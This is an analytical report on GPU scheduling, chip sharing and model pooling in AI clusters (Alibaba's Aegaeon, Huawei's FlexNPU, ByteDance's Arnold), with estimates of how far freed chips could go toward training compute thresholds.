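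In the four-machine cluster, the scheduler could also repair its bad placement by moving D onto machine 3 next to C, leaving machine 4 empty for E or B. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) describes a scheduler that does this after every job starts or ends. It saves a small job, stops it and restarts it on another machine, which took about eight seconds on average on the test cluster. It doesn't move the parts of jobs that fill a whole machine. If the cluster has enough one-chip jobs to fill odd gaps, the method leaves at most two more machines partly full than necessary.

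The table lists these results alongside those from ZTE and Alibaba. All are gains in some measure of how many chips are allocated or busy, but the measures and the baseline schedulers differ.

| Study | Test | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, packing | 8,000 GPUs, real cluster | original scheduler | 4–5% |
| Duan and colleagues | 10,365 GPUs, real cluster | nine months earlier | 14.5% |
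| Zhou and Wu | replay of two real job logs | best of six other schedulers | 0.7% and 2% |
| Zhou and Wu | 32 GPUs, real cluster | best of six other schedulers | 16% |
| Mamirov | 64 GPUs, simulated | best of four simple rules | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | replay of real job logs | best existing chip-sharing scheduler | 29% |

Cluster size probably explains much of the difference between Zhou's and Wu's results. One half-empty machine leaves an eighth of the chips idle in a cluster of 32, but only one chip in 2,000 in a cluster of 8,000. Large clusters also have more jobs waiting, so the scheduler is more likely to find one that fits. The gains of 0.7% and 2% are also small because the other schedulers were already good, and one of them used GFS's placement rule.

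Averages can hide bad periods, though. Zhou and Wu examined 90 minutes of the log from Alibaba. The other schedulers left 10–20% of the GPUs idle throughout, even though jobs were waiting. More than 90% of the blocked jobs needed over 30 whole machines, or more than 240 GPUs, but the other schedulers had only 20–30 machines completely empty. Moving small jobs out of the way let the large ones start, and those are the jobs that matter most for training large models.

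### Where large training runs limit the gain

Large jobs are rare on training clusters but take up most of the GPU time. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Meta's clusters, where more than 90% of jobs use fewer than 8 GPUs and account for less than 10% of GPU time, while jobs on 256 or more GPUs account for over half. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) found the same pattern in an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that served a single language-model project. Jobs on 17 or more machines, or at least 136 GPUs, made up 3.3% of all jobs but accounted for 73% of GPU time. Zhang and Liao found that only 0.7% of job executions in Alibaba's 2026 log requested more than eight chips, but that cluster mostly does inference.

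Better packing does little for large jobs, because they already fill whole machines. Duan and colleagues found that 70% of the job components in Alibaba's cluster requested all eight GPUs of a machine in October 2024, more than three times the share in 2020. Almost all requested whole GPUs, whereas in 2020, 80% requested only part of one. A large run also tends to hold its chips for weeks, and during that time their allocation rate is 100%, so better scheduling can't raise it.

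Suppose large runs hold 60% of a cluster all the time, and better scheduling raises allocation on the other 40% of the chips from 75% to 90%. The relative gain on those chips is 20%, but allocation across the whole cluster rises only from 90% to 96%, a gain of less than 7%. ZTE's results are consistent with this. Its packing method shortened the estimated training time for every size of job except the largest, which used 2,048 GPUs.

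Starting a very large run can temporarily lower allocation, because the scheduler has to clear thousands of chips first. He, Jiang and colleagues simulated this for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025). Their scheduler, Arnold, received four hours' notice that a run would need more than 1,200 machines. As it reserved them, the cluster's allocation rate fell from 90% to below 50%. Arnold limited the loss by letting short jobs use the reserved machines if it predicted that they would finish in time.

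This loss is small for a long run. If allocation falls steadily from 90% to 50% over four hours in a cluster of 16,000 chips, the cluster loses about 13,000 chip-hours. That is about 0.2% of the 6.9 million chip-hours used in a month of training on 9,600 chips, though a developer that often starts large runs would lose this much each time.

Scheduling can still help large runs by choosing which machines they use. ByteDance's engineers split a model into consecutive stages on different chips and run several copies of it on different data, so chips have to exchange results with both neighbouring stages and the other copies. ByteDance's network joins machines into groups, and traffic between groups takes a longer path. In He and colleagues' tests, spreading an exchange over more groups cut the data rate by up to 17% when many chips took part and by up to 70% for direct transfers between two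 chips.

Arnold uses this information to decide which parts of the model go into the same group of machines. On a 208-GPU job, it made training 5.7% faster than ByteDance's earlier system, MegaScale. On a run with more than 9,600 GPUs, the gain was 10.6%, enough to finish a month-long run about three days early. The larger run took up more than half the cluster, which left fewer possible placements. The gain was still larger because a bigger model on more machines spends more of its time exchanging data.

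This gain raises MFU and leaves the allocation rate unchanged. It may shrink during a run, because replacing broken machines changes the best placement. Calculating a new placement and moving the job each time would add too much overhead, according to He and colleagues. They suggest reserving spare machines in advance. Until the main run needs them, these machines could run jobs that the scheduler can stop at any moment.

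## What sharing and pooling chips saves when models are served

Better scheduling adds little to large training runs, but serving finished models leaves more chip capacity unused. A small model may need only a fraction of a chip, and a model with few users may occupy chips all day that sit idle between requests. Virtualisation and pooling can recover some of this capacity. Alibaba pooled the chips for 47 of its models and cut the number serving them from 1,192 to 213, or 82%.

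### Four ways to split a chip

The simplest method is time-slicing, in which the chip runs one program, pauses it and runs the next. When one program has nothing to do, another can use the whole chip. But nothing stops a program from taking more than its share. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* warns that a program that runs out of memory may disrupt the others, and that one with a heavy workload can slow them down. Microsoft generally advises its cloud customers not to use time-slicing for services that guarantee a certain speed.

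Programs can also run at the same time on different parts of a chip, using NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). This helps when each program's kernels are too small to keep the whole chip busy, but the programs still aren't well protected from one another.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA offers on its last three generations of data-centre chips, divides the hardware itself into up to seven partitions, each with its own memory, cache and processing cores. Jobs in different partitions can't slow one another down, but the partitions come in fixed sizes. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) describes the rules for an A100 with 80 GB of memory, which has seven slices of processing cores and eight of memory. A chatbot with 7 billion parameters needs 14–16 GB, so it gets a 20 GB partition. Seven of the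 smallest partitions use only seven of the eight memory slices, which leaves 10 GB idle.

Each size of partition can also start only at certain positions on the chip. The four-slice partition can start only at the first position, so a one-slice job in the second position blocks it even though six of the seven processing slices are free. The same kind of fragmentation leaves machines half-empty in a training cluster.

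Software slices are more flexible. HAMi, an open-source project hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), lets the owner give each job a chosen share of a chip's memory and processing power. Huawei has a similar tool, FlexNPU, for its Ascend AI chips. *FlexNPU* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small library inside the application intercepts each instruction meant for the chip and passes it to a background program, which keeps a table matching virtual chips to real ones and decides when each instruction runs. The model's data takes a different route, so this extra step adds little delay.

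Huawei Cloud's manual *Using FlexNPU to Virtualize and Isolate NPU Resources* (2026) describes software that can divide a chip into virtual chips with as little as 5% of its processing power each, adjustable in steps of 1%. But a machine with one chip can host at most three virtual chips, and a larger machine can host at most two per physical chip. The manual lists only three supported models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

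### Huawei's 30% and other self-reported gains

In November 2025 Huawei announced Flex:ai, free software that can split a chip into slices of 10%. Xinhua's *Huawei unveils open-source technology to tackle AI computing inefficiency* (2025) reports that it raises average utilisation by 30% in certain scenarios, which the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 describes as training or running small models where each task would otherwise have a chip to itself.

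The 30% figure does not cover Flex:ai's two other parts. One pools idle capacity from machines across a cluster, so that a server without AI chips can send its work over the network to a chip elsewhere. The other schedules jobs onto local and remote slices according to each job's priority and needs.

It is also unclear whether the claimed gain is relative or in percentage points. 鉅亨網 puts average utilisation across the industry at 30–40%. Starting from 35%, a relative gain of 30% would raise utilisation to about 45%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would raise it to 65%. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted at the launch that Huawei had not yet released the code, documentation or benchmarks, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

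CNCF publishes case studies of companies that use HAMi. The results are self-reported, and no study describes a controlled comparison. *NIO improves GPU utilization for autonomous driving workloads with HAMi* is the most detailed. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, has about 600 GPUs for its self-driving software. Its simulation jobs, which process recorded video and radar data, each need little computing power and can wait. Sharing chips between these jobs cut the GPU-hours they used by about 30%, and simulations that had taken three days finished in two. The two figures are roughly consistent, since using 30% fewer GPU-hours means doing 1.43 times as much work per GPU-hour, and finishing in two days instead of three means running 1.5 times as fast.

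NIO reports a bigger change for automated software tests, which spend most of their time compiling code on ordinary processors. Their average GPU utilisation rose from 5–10% to 30–50%, which the case study describes as a fourfold gain in one place and tenfold in another. For some simulations, NIO found that slices of a sixth of a chip worked best, and that slices of an eighth lowered total output because the software spent more time managing the slices.

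The technology arm of the Chinese logistics company SF Express reports its savings in chips instead. According to CNCF's *Effective GPU*, it saved 37 GPUs by running 65 services on 28, and 13 GPUs by running 19 test services on 6. Both savings are the number of services minus the number of chips, which assumes that every service previously had its own GPU. If some services already shared GPUs, the real savings were smaller than the 57% and 68% these numbers imply.

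Academic systems show savings of a similar size. Gu and colleagues cite gShare, which cut GPU use by 43–63% while still meeting most users' speed targets. They also cite an early version of the system described in *Prism*, by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, which shifts memory between models that share chips. That early version more than halved costs.

### Jobs that already fill their chips

Slicing helps only if a job leaves part of its chip unused. Another CNCF case study describes a company that used to run one model on each card. Its small models used 15–20% of a card's memory, and slicing let eight or more of them share one card. Its large models could fill a card, leaving no memory for a second model.

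Gu and colleagues measured the effect of virtualisation alone by running a model with 8 billion parameters on an Ascend chip, first directly and then through FlexNPU. Output rose from 978 to 988 tokens per second, a gain of 1%.

For the same reason, the users in these case studies keep large training jobs on whole chips. NIO does so by default. The company in CNCF's *Scaling machine learning infrastructure with GPU virtualization using Kubernetes and HAMi* reports nearly tripling its GPU utilisation, but it gives training jobs dedicated chips and shares memory only between inference services. Even a training run with an MFU of 20% usually fills its chips' memory, which leaves no room for a second job. A second job that delayed one chip would also delay all the others that need its results.

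Large models that serve users fall somewhere in between, because they fill a chip's memory but use its processing power unevenly. During the first phase of a request, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Many operators assign separate chips to each phase, and the split can be a poor match for the requests that arrive.

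Gu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, on 384 Ascend 910C chips. The original setup assigned 96 chips to prefill and 288 to decoding. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the prefill chips could handle 490 requests per second and the decoding chips 812, so prefill limited the system to 490. When FlexNPU let all the chips do both kinds of work, output rose by 26%. With answers of 4,000 tokens, decoding was the bottleneck and the gain was only 5%. That 5% is uncertain because the paper gives the original setup's rate for the longer answers as 147 requests per second in one table and 53 in another.

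Even the 26% depends on comparing FlexNPU with a poorly chosen fixed split. If output grows in proportion to the number of chips, a fixed split of about 137 prefill and 247 decoding chips would have handled nearly 700 requests per second, more than the 618 that FlexNPU reached. FlexNPU's advantage is that nobody has to guess the right split in advance or change it when the requests change.

Chips that serve users also have short gaps between requests. In *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed requests from an AI coding service on a chip that served one small model. The chip was busy 64% of the time. Half of the gaps they counted were shorter than 2.6 seconds, and 99% were shorter than 18 seconds. Ordinary schedulers can't use gaps this short, because moving a job to another machine takes minutes.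 Liu and colleagues' system runs single layers of low-priority models in the gaps, and it produced 1.1 to 2.29 times as many tokens as the alternatives they tested. On four chips that each served a different stream of requests, at most 20% of the idle time coincided, which makes the gaps harder to use for a job that needs many chips at once.

### Alibaba's rarely used models

Slicing chips is of limited use to a company that offers hundreds of language models, because most of the models are too big to share a chip with many others. Alibaba Cloud has this problem with Model Studio, which serves a large catalogue of models to customers. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 167.6 million requests to 779 models running on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94% of models received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs, or about 5,300. On average, each of those GPUs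 handled about a sixteenth as many requests as a GPU assigned to a popular model.

Memory limits how many of these models can share a chip. A model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The chip also needs room for the KV cache, the intermediate results it stores for every token of every conversation in progress. An 80 GB chip has room for two such models and their caches, but not three. Models on Alibaba's service average 25 GB, so a chip can hold two or three. Even with two models on a chip, each has less room for its cache, as *WarmServe* (2025) points out, which limits how many users each can serve at once.

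The alternative is to keep most models in the machine's ordinary memory and load one onto a chip when a request arrives. This removes the memory limit, but earlier systems that did it let a model keep its chip until it had finished answering. They therefore needed a chip for every active model, meaning every model with at least one request in progress. Xiang and colleagues derived a formula for the average number:

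E[m] = M(1 − e^(−λT))

M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests each model receives per second, and T is the average number of seconds it takes to answer one. A model is active at a given moment if a request for it has arrived in the last T seconds. If requests arrive at random, the probability that none has arrived is e^(−λT), so the probability that the model is active is 1 − e^(−λT). The average number of active models is therefore M(1 − e^(−λT)).

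In Alibaba's data, each model received 0.037 requests per second, or one every 27 seconds, and an answer took 16.79 seconds. With 100 models, about 47 are active at any time. (Xiang and colleagues give 46.55, while the rounded inputs give 46.3.) The 100 models together receive 3.7 requests per second, which about two chips could handle if all the requests were for one model, based on the paper's estimate for a well-tuned system. Because the requests are spread across 100 models, they need about 47 chips, and each chip serves on average a little more than two models.

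### Switching models between tokens

Aegaeon needs fewer chips than there are active models because it can interrupt a model partway through an answer. This works because a chip can generate tokens faster than the service has promised to deliver them. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, users should receive a token every 100 milliseconds and the chip needs 25 milliseconds to produce one. In three seconds the chip generates 120 tokens for each user of a model, enough to last 12 seconds. It can spend the other nine seconds on other models without users noticing, as long as it returns in time.

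In the example, three models share a chip and each gets a three-second turn. Switching between them takes another three seconds in total, so a full round takes 12 seconds, and every token arrives on time. Each model needs a quarter of the chip's time, so three models leave a quarter for switching and a fourth active model would leave none. At these speeds, 47 active models would need about 16 chips for writing answers instead of 47.

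Aegaeon handles the first token of an answer separately, because reading a prompt can take about as long as loading a model. It reserves some chips for reading prompts and groups up to eight requests for the same model, so that these chips don't have to load a new model for every request.

None of this works if switching is slow, and with standard software, switching to a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 26.9 seconds. The chip had to move the old model's KV cache out, clean up its memory, restart the program that runs the models, load the new model and bring back its cache. Xiang and colleagues cut this by up to 97%, to less than a second, with three changes:

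- Aegaeon starts the program that runs the models once and keeps it running, replacing only the model and its cache. This removed more than 80% of the delay.
- It manages the chip's memory itself, so there is nothing to clean up, and keeps copies of the models ready in the machine's ordinary memory. Loading had been using less than a tenth of the available connection speed. If the chip has room, Aegaeon loads the next model while the current one is still working.
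- It moves the caches in the background, and a model starts writing as soon as the first conversation it needs has arrived.

Loading the next model ahead of time made about half of the switches almost instant. Preloading requires spare memory, so Xiang and colleagues had to turn it off on A10 chips, which have only 24 GB.

### The test on 16 chips

Xiang and colleagues tested Aegaeon on 16 H800 chips. Six processed prompts and ten generated answers. Most of the models had 6 to 14 billion parameters. The requests came from a public collection of chatbot conversations and arrived at random times. The system had to deliver at least 90% of tokens on time, with a limit of 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one.

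When each model received one request every ten seconds, Aegaeon could serve 70 models. That is the basis for the claim that it supports seven models per GPU, which counts only the ten chips that generate answers. The figure across all 16 chips is 4.4. Aegaeon handled twice the load of ServerlessLLM, an earlier system that loads models on demand but doesn't interrupt answers in progress. When each model received a request every two seconds, Aegaeon handled 2.5 times as much as ServerlessLLM. MuxServe, which keeps its models on the chips permanently, never put more than two on a chip and so served at most 32.

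Aegaeon's lead shrank when deadlines were tighter. With targets of 3 seconds for the first token and 30 milliseconds for each later one, it still served more models than either rival. At 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, it no longer beat MuxServe. This fits the example, because a chip that needs 25 milliseconds per token has no time to spare if users expect one every 20. Pooling of this kind is more useful for chatbots, whose users read more slowly than the chip generates text, than for services that promise very fast answers.

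### From 1,192 chips to 213

Alibaba then ran Aegaeon on its live service for more than three months. It served 47 models on 213 H20s, a chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export controls. Alibaba had previously used 1,192 H20s for the same models. Twenty-eight of the models had 1.8 to 7 billion parameters and ran on one chip each, and the other 19 had 32 to 72 billion and ran on four chips each. Over a 70-hour period, Xiang and colleagues saw no missed speed targets or interruptions.

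Xiang and colleagues also report that GPU utilisation rose from 13.3–33.9% to 48.1%, a factor of 1.4 to 3.6, while the number of chips fell by a factor of 5.6. These factors differ partly because the 82% saving is in the number of chips needed to answer a fixed set of requests, while utilisation is how busy the chips are. The earlier range also comes from only two groups of chips, one serving the least busy model and one the busiest. If the old chips had done the same work with the same efficiency, their average utilisation would have been 48.1% divided by 5.6, or 8.6%, which is lower than either reading. Many of the 1,192 old chips were probably spares that did even less than the ones measured.

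The model sizes also suggest that much of the saving came from letting 47 models share one set of spare chips instead of each having its own. One copy of every model would need 28 chips for the small models and 76 for the large ones, or 104 in total. Alibaba had been using more than eleven times that number, and the new pool still has about twice that number. Xiang and colleagues explain that the service keeps extra chips for busy periods and breakdowns. A company that kept fewer spares to begin with would save less.

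The 47 models receive the same requests as before, so delivered compute rises only if the company uses the 979 freed chips for other work.

### What the saving means for a whole fleet

The 1,192 chips were about 4% of the 30,000 in Xiang and colleagues' sample. To estimate what Aegaeon could do for all 30,000, suppose that it saved 82% of the chips assigned to every rarely used model:

- 17.7% of 30,000 chips is 5,310.
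- 82% of 5,310 is about 4,350 chips, or 14.5% of the fleet.
- The other 25,650 chips would do the work of all 30,000, so the fleet could do 30,000 ÷ 25,650, or about 1.17 times, as much.

The table compares this estimate with a lower estimate, the deployment itself, and the result if the 82% saving applied to the whole fleet.

| Case | Chips freed | Share of fleet | Capacity compared with before |
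|---|---|---|---|
| The 47 models, as deployed | 979 | 3.3% | 1.03× |
| All rarely used models, at 4.5 chips per model | 1,990 | 6.6% | 1.07× |
| All rarely used models, at an 82% saving | 4,350 | 14.5% | 1.17× |
| Every model, at an 82% saving | 24,600 | 82% | 5.6× |

The lower estimate allows for the possibility that the 47 models may not be typical. Before Aegaeon, Alibaba used an average of 25 chips for each of them, but only about 7 for each of the roughly 733 rarely used models in the sample. Aegaeon cut the average for the 47 to about 4.5 chips. If it reached the same average for the rest, it would save 37% of their chips, compared with 82% for the 47. The true saving could be higher, since 19 of the 47 are large models and the average model on the service is smaller.

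How busy the other models are also matters, and the sources conflict on this. According to slides from the conference talk by Xiang and colleagues, the sample covers one hour, which would mean that each rarely used model received an average of 0.86 requests per second, 23 times the 0.037 in the formula. A model that busy is active almost all the time and leaves few gaps for others to fill. If the sample covered a whole day, the average would be 0.036, which fits the formula almost exactly. The one-hour figure is probably wrong, but if it is right, 1.17 is too high.

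The calculation also assumes that popular models gain nothing from pooling, which may understate the saving. Xiang and colleagues found that requests for popular models sometimes exceed the capacity set aside for them, so those models need spare chips too, and a shared pool could supply some of these. Stricter speed targets would lower the estimated saving, as would counting the chips a company uses for training, which Aegaeon doesn't affect.

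Headlines left most of this out. Slashdot's *Alibaba Cloud Says It Cut Nvidia AI GPU Use By 82%*, which repeats a story from Tom's Hardware, gives the impression that the company needed only a fifth of its chips, though the text below the headline says the cut was from 1,192 chips to 213. Alibaba Cloud (2025) more carefully limits the 82% to "dozens of models" on a platform that offers more than 200.

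The 1.17 figure is also specific to a company with many rarely used models. A developer that serves a handful of its own models to millions of people has few chips waiting for rare requests, so pooling frees a smaller share of its chips. If rarely used models take up 5% of its chips, an 82% saving on those chips frees only about 4% of its total.

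## Whether freed chips can be turned into a large training run

Pooling could free roughly 4,350 of Alibaba's 30,000 chips, based on the higher of the two estimates for its rarely used models. Those chips matter for a compute threshold only if Alibaba can train a large model with them. That is much harder than filling them with small jobs, because pretraining, when a model learns from an enormous body of text, is one job that thousands of chips do together.

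### What a large run needs

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro, the largest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. About 4,200 chips as fast as an H100 could do that in 90 days if training used 30% of their peak computing speed.

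*How DeepSeek Did It* reports that DeepSeek trained its earlier models V3 and R1 on a single cluster of 2,048 H800s. Other developers use more chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, puts the number for training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, although a few GPUs can run the finished model.

These chips have to keep pace with one another. Each processes part of a batch of text, and then they combine their results into a single adjustment of the parameters before starting the next batch. V4-Pro's batches held up to 94.4 million tokens, so the run needed at least 350,000 of them. If the run lasted 90 days, each batch took at most 22 seconds on average. One late chip holds up all the others, so a mixture of chip types runs at the speed of the slowest unless engineers give the slower chips less work.

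The model also has to fit in the chips' memory. At 16 bits per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 3.2 terabytes, enough to fill forty 80 GB chips. Training needs more memory for parameter adjustments and intermediate results.

Developers split a model of that size across chips in two main ways. Tensor parallelism divides each large calculation among several chips, which then exchange results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, so a chip only passes its output to the next one. Tensor parallelism needs very fast links, which usually exist only inside one machine or rack. The links between the eight H100s in a machine run at 900 gigabytes per second, according to *RLBoost* (2025).

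Finally, the chips have to stay together for weeks. Beam's pretraining took 22 days and Meta's Llama 3 run took at least 54.

### Where the free chips are

Chips that serve customers are often too scattered for a large training run. Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FlexPipe*, analysed two weeks of data from Alibaba's serving clusters. The chance of getting one GPU with more than 85% of its memory free was 8.7%, and the chance of getting four in the same machine was 0.02%. In 78% of requests for tensor parallelism, the cluster had no suitable group of neighbouring chips, so the model had to use a pipeline instead.

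Part of the scatter comes from the hardware. One of the two clusters has 468 GPUs in 430 machines. If every machine has at least one GPU, at most 12 can have four, however few jobs are running. The other cluster has 1,175 GPUs in 927 machines. Platforms of this kind also spread copies of a service over many machines so that one breakdown doesn't stop all of them.

Lin and colleagues measured the delay added by splitting a model with 66 billion parameters into more stages. Each handover between stages took 2.1 milliseconds. With four stages, handovers took 6.3 milliseconds, about 2% of the time for one pass through the model. With 32 stages, they took 65.1 milliseconds, or 17%. Output falls by less than these percentages, because a stage can work on other requests while it waits. Training puts more load on the links between chips, since results also travel backwards through the stages and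 the chips have to combine their adjustments to the model.

Poor placement slows training too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a badly scattered job on 512 GPUs can take two to three times as long, and ByteDance gained 10.6% from better placement on a run that already had most of a cluster to itself. Adding network capacity does not always help, because a poor assignment of jobs to machines can overload some paths while the network as a whole has capacity to spare (*The Life of a Token*, 2026).

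Some freed chips are in a different data centre from the training cluster. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes companies that keep their serving clusters in separate data centres, connected by links of 10–200 gigabits per second. The links inside an H100 machine are 36 to 720 times as fast. Researchers are working on training across small, distant clusters, and Barnett lists progress on this among the developments that could weaken training thresholds.

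Serving chips also stay idle only for a while. In a 24-hour log of requests to Microsoft's services, Gao and colleagues found that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests, and within one five-minute window the busiest second had 4.2 times the average. An owner who lends out every idle chip has to take many of them back each day. A pretraining run that loses a few hundred chips has to stop and restart, and Beam typically lost about an hour when this happened.

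These obstacles affect some freed chips more than others. Slicing frees parts of chips, and quiet periods free whole chips for minutes or hours. Pooling can free whole chips permanently. Alibaba's 213-chip pool already includes spares for busy periods, so the other 979 chips don't have to be returned when demand rises. Some of them served large models in groups of four, so they probably have fast links to their neighbours.

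The 0.02% figure also describes only what happened to be free at a given moment. An owner with months to plan could move services around until whole machines were empty, or put the freed machines in one hall with a new network. That would take time and money, but Alibaba's data don't rule it out.

### What 4,350 freed chips could do

Suppose the owner solves all of these problems, and suppose the freed chips are H20s, like those in Alibaba's deployment. An H20 has a 16-bit peak of about 148 trillion FLOP/s, 15% of an H100's. At an MFU of 30%, the freed chips deliver:

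4,350 × 1.48×10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 1.9×10^17 FLOP/s

That comes to 1.5×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so reaching 10^25 would take about 600 days. Better training software would shorten this, but the run would still take almost a year at an MFU of 50%, the top of NVIDIA's healthy range.

| Chips used for training | FLOP in 90 days at 30% MFU | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 979 H20s (freed in Alibaba's deployment) | 3.4×10^23 | 7.3 years |
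| 1,990 H20s (lower estimate for rarely used models) | 6.9×10^23 | 3.6 years |
| 4,350 H20s (higher estimate) | 1.5×10^24 | 600 days |
| 30,000 H20s (the whole fleet) | 1.0×10^25 | 87 days |
| 4,350 H100s | 1.0×10^25 | 90 days |

The result depends heavily on the type of chip. If Alibaba's 30,000 chips were all H20s, it would need almost all of them to reach the threshold in three months, but 4,350 H100s would be enough. The fleet is probably a mixture that includes H800s, which have the same peak performance as H100s, so freeing several thousand of those could be enough. The table's figures are therefore reasonable for an owner that pools H20s but too low for one that pools faster chips.

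A run of 1.5×10^24 FLOP is still large. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP. The 4,350 H20s could match that in 150 days. They could also push a developer already close to a threshold over it. Adding 90 days of their compute to V4-Pro's pretraining would have raised the total from 9.7×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

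### Training work that suits scattered chips

Developers also use their chips for work other than pretraining, and much of it is less demanding. The most important example is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Researchers call each attempt a rollout. In the *ThunderSync* tests (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model made eight attempts at each of 32 programming problems before every adjustment.

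Rollouts don't depend on one another, so each can run on any group of chips that can together hold the model. Gao and colleagues found that rollouts took over 70% of training time for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting 70% to more than 90%.

The adjustments still need tightly linked chips, though one machine may be enough for a mid-sized model. Kang and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters on a single machine with eight GPUs. It reached their target score on a test of software repairs after 121 GPU-hours, or about 15 hours on that machine. The usual method took 234 GPU-hours. In that method, the chips that make the adjustments wait for every rollout to finish, and they sat idle for 49.5% of each round.

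This division of labour suits spot chips, which the provider can take back at short notice. *RLBoost* kept the adjustments on one or two reserved machines with eight H100s each and ran rollouts on spot machines with two each, because small groups of leftover chips are easier to get. *Spotlight* (2026), which is about RL for image generators, explains that the work is split because spot GPUs are spread over many machines with slow links between them. Image rollouts all finish at about the same time, though, so the spot chips then sit idle until the adjustment is over.

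Generating synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another, is ordinary inference and has the same advantages. Many experiments are small enough to run on one machine, as is fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training.

Most of a developer's research compute budget goes to work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of the research group Epoch AI report that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Among Chinese developers, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and 12.3% at Z.ai in the year to June 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

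These shares are rough because they rest on assumed rental prices and an assumed MFU. They are also shares of spending, so the shares of operations may differ. The remaining 77–90% includes some large experiments that need a proper training cluster, and the companies don't say how much.

### Lending serving chips at night

DeepSeek reported in early 2025, in an account that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, that it used all its inference machines for customers during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. Over the 24 hours it reported, the service used 278 machines at its peak and about 227 on average, each with eight H800 chips.

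The capacity that could be freed is the gap between peak and average use, which is 51 machines, or about 410 chips, averaged over the day. If DeepSeek used them for training at an MFU of 30%, they would deliver about 9.5×10^23 FLOP in 90 days, less than a tenth of 10^25. DeepSeek's service has probably grown since then, but so have its training runs.

Intermittently free chips are useful only to jobs that can stop at any moment, and DeepSeek has designed its RL software for such interruptions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that can stop a rollout after any token and saves intermediate results as it runs, so the rollout can later resume from the same point without reprocessing the whole conversation. Training jobs can therefore release their chips quickly when the cluster's scheduler reclaims them, without losing progress, which keeps more of the cluster busy.

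A company could also leave the chips in place and run both customer requests and rollouts on them. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s serving a small model and found that the chips' processing cores were busy 18.9% of the time on average. Switching idle chips to rollouts and back was too slow, because reloading a model takes tens of seconds and demand can jump within a second. Their system keeps a customer model and a rollout model on the same chip and gives customer requests priority.

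With 16–48 training GPUs and 16–64 serving GPUs, RL ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips, and the service still met its speed targets. Some of that gain must come from having more chips. The test also used models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than V4-Pro, and a larger rollout model would take up more of the memory needed to serve customers.

### What this adds to a large run

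How much scattered chips can contribute to a model depends on how much of its training is RL, and developers publish little about that. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that 85% of the compute for its model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of an openly available base model. That figure doesn't separate RL from other additional training, and a company that starts from someone else's base model naturally has a high share. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI to post-training (the work done after pretraining) and to more RL compute on one base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on scaling up RL.

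Even if RL does take a large share, the freed chips would add few operations, because RL uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5–20% for RL in the main text and a lower range in their appendix. At 5–20%, 4,350 H20s would deliver 2.5×10^23 to 1.0×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, at most a tenth of 10^25. Whether rollouts count towards a legal threshold at all is a separate question.

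The larger effect is indirect. A developer that moves rollouts, synthetic data generation and small experiments onto freed serving chips can give more of its tightly linked training cluster to pretraining. The serving chips never have to join the large run, so it matters much less that they are scattered and connected by slow links.

How much this matters depends on how many H100s the H20s can replace. By peak performance, 4,350 H20s equal about 650 H100s. But memory speed usually limits how fast a chip generates text, and an H20's memory is slightly faster than an H100's, so for generation alone the 4,350 might replace about as many H100s. Real rollouts fall in between because the model also has to read text, which depends on arithmetic speed. Gao and colleagues found that 77–86% of the tokens in their rollouts were text for the model to read, such as the results of its earlier actions.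 Chips can skip some of this reading by reusing saved computations.

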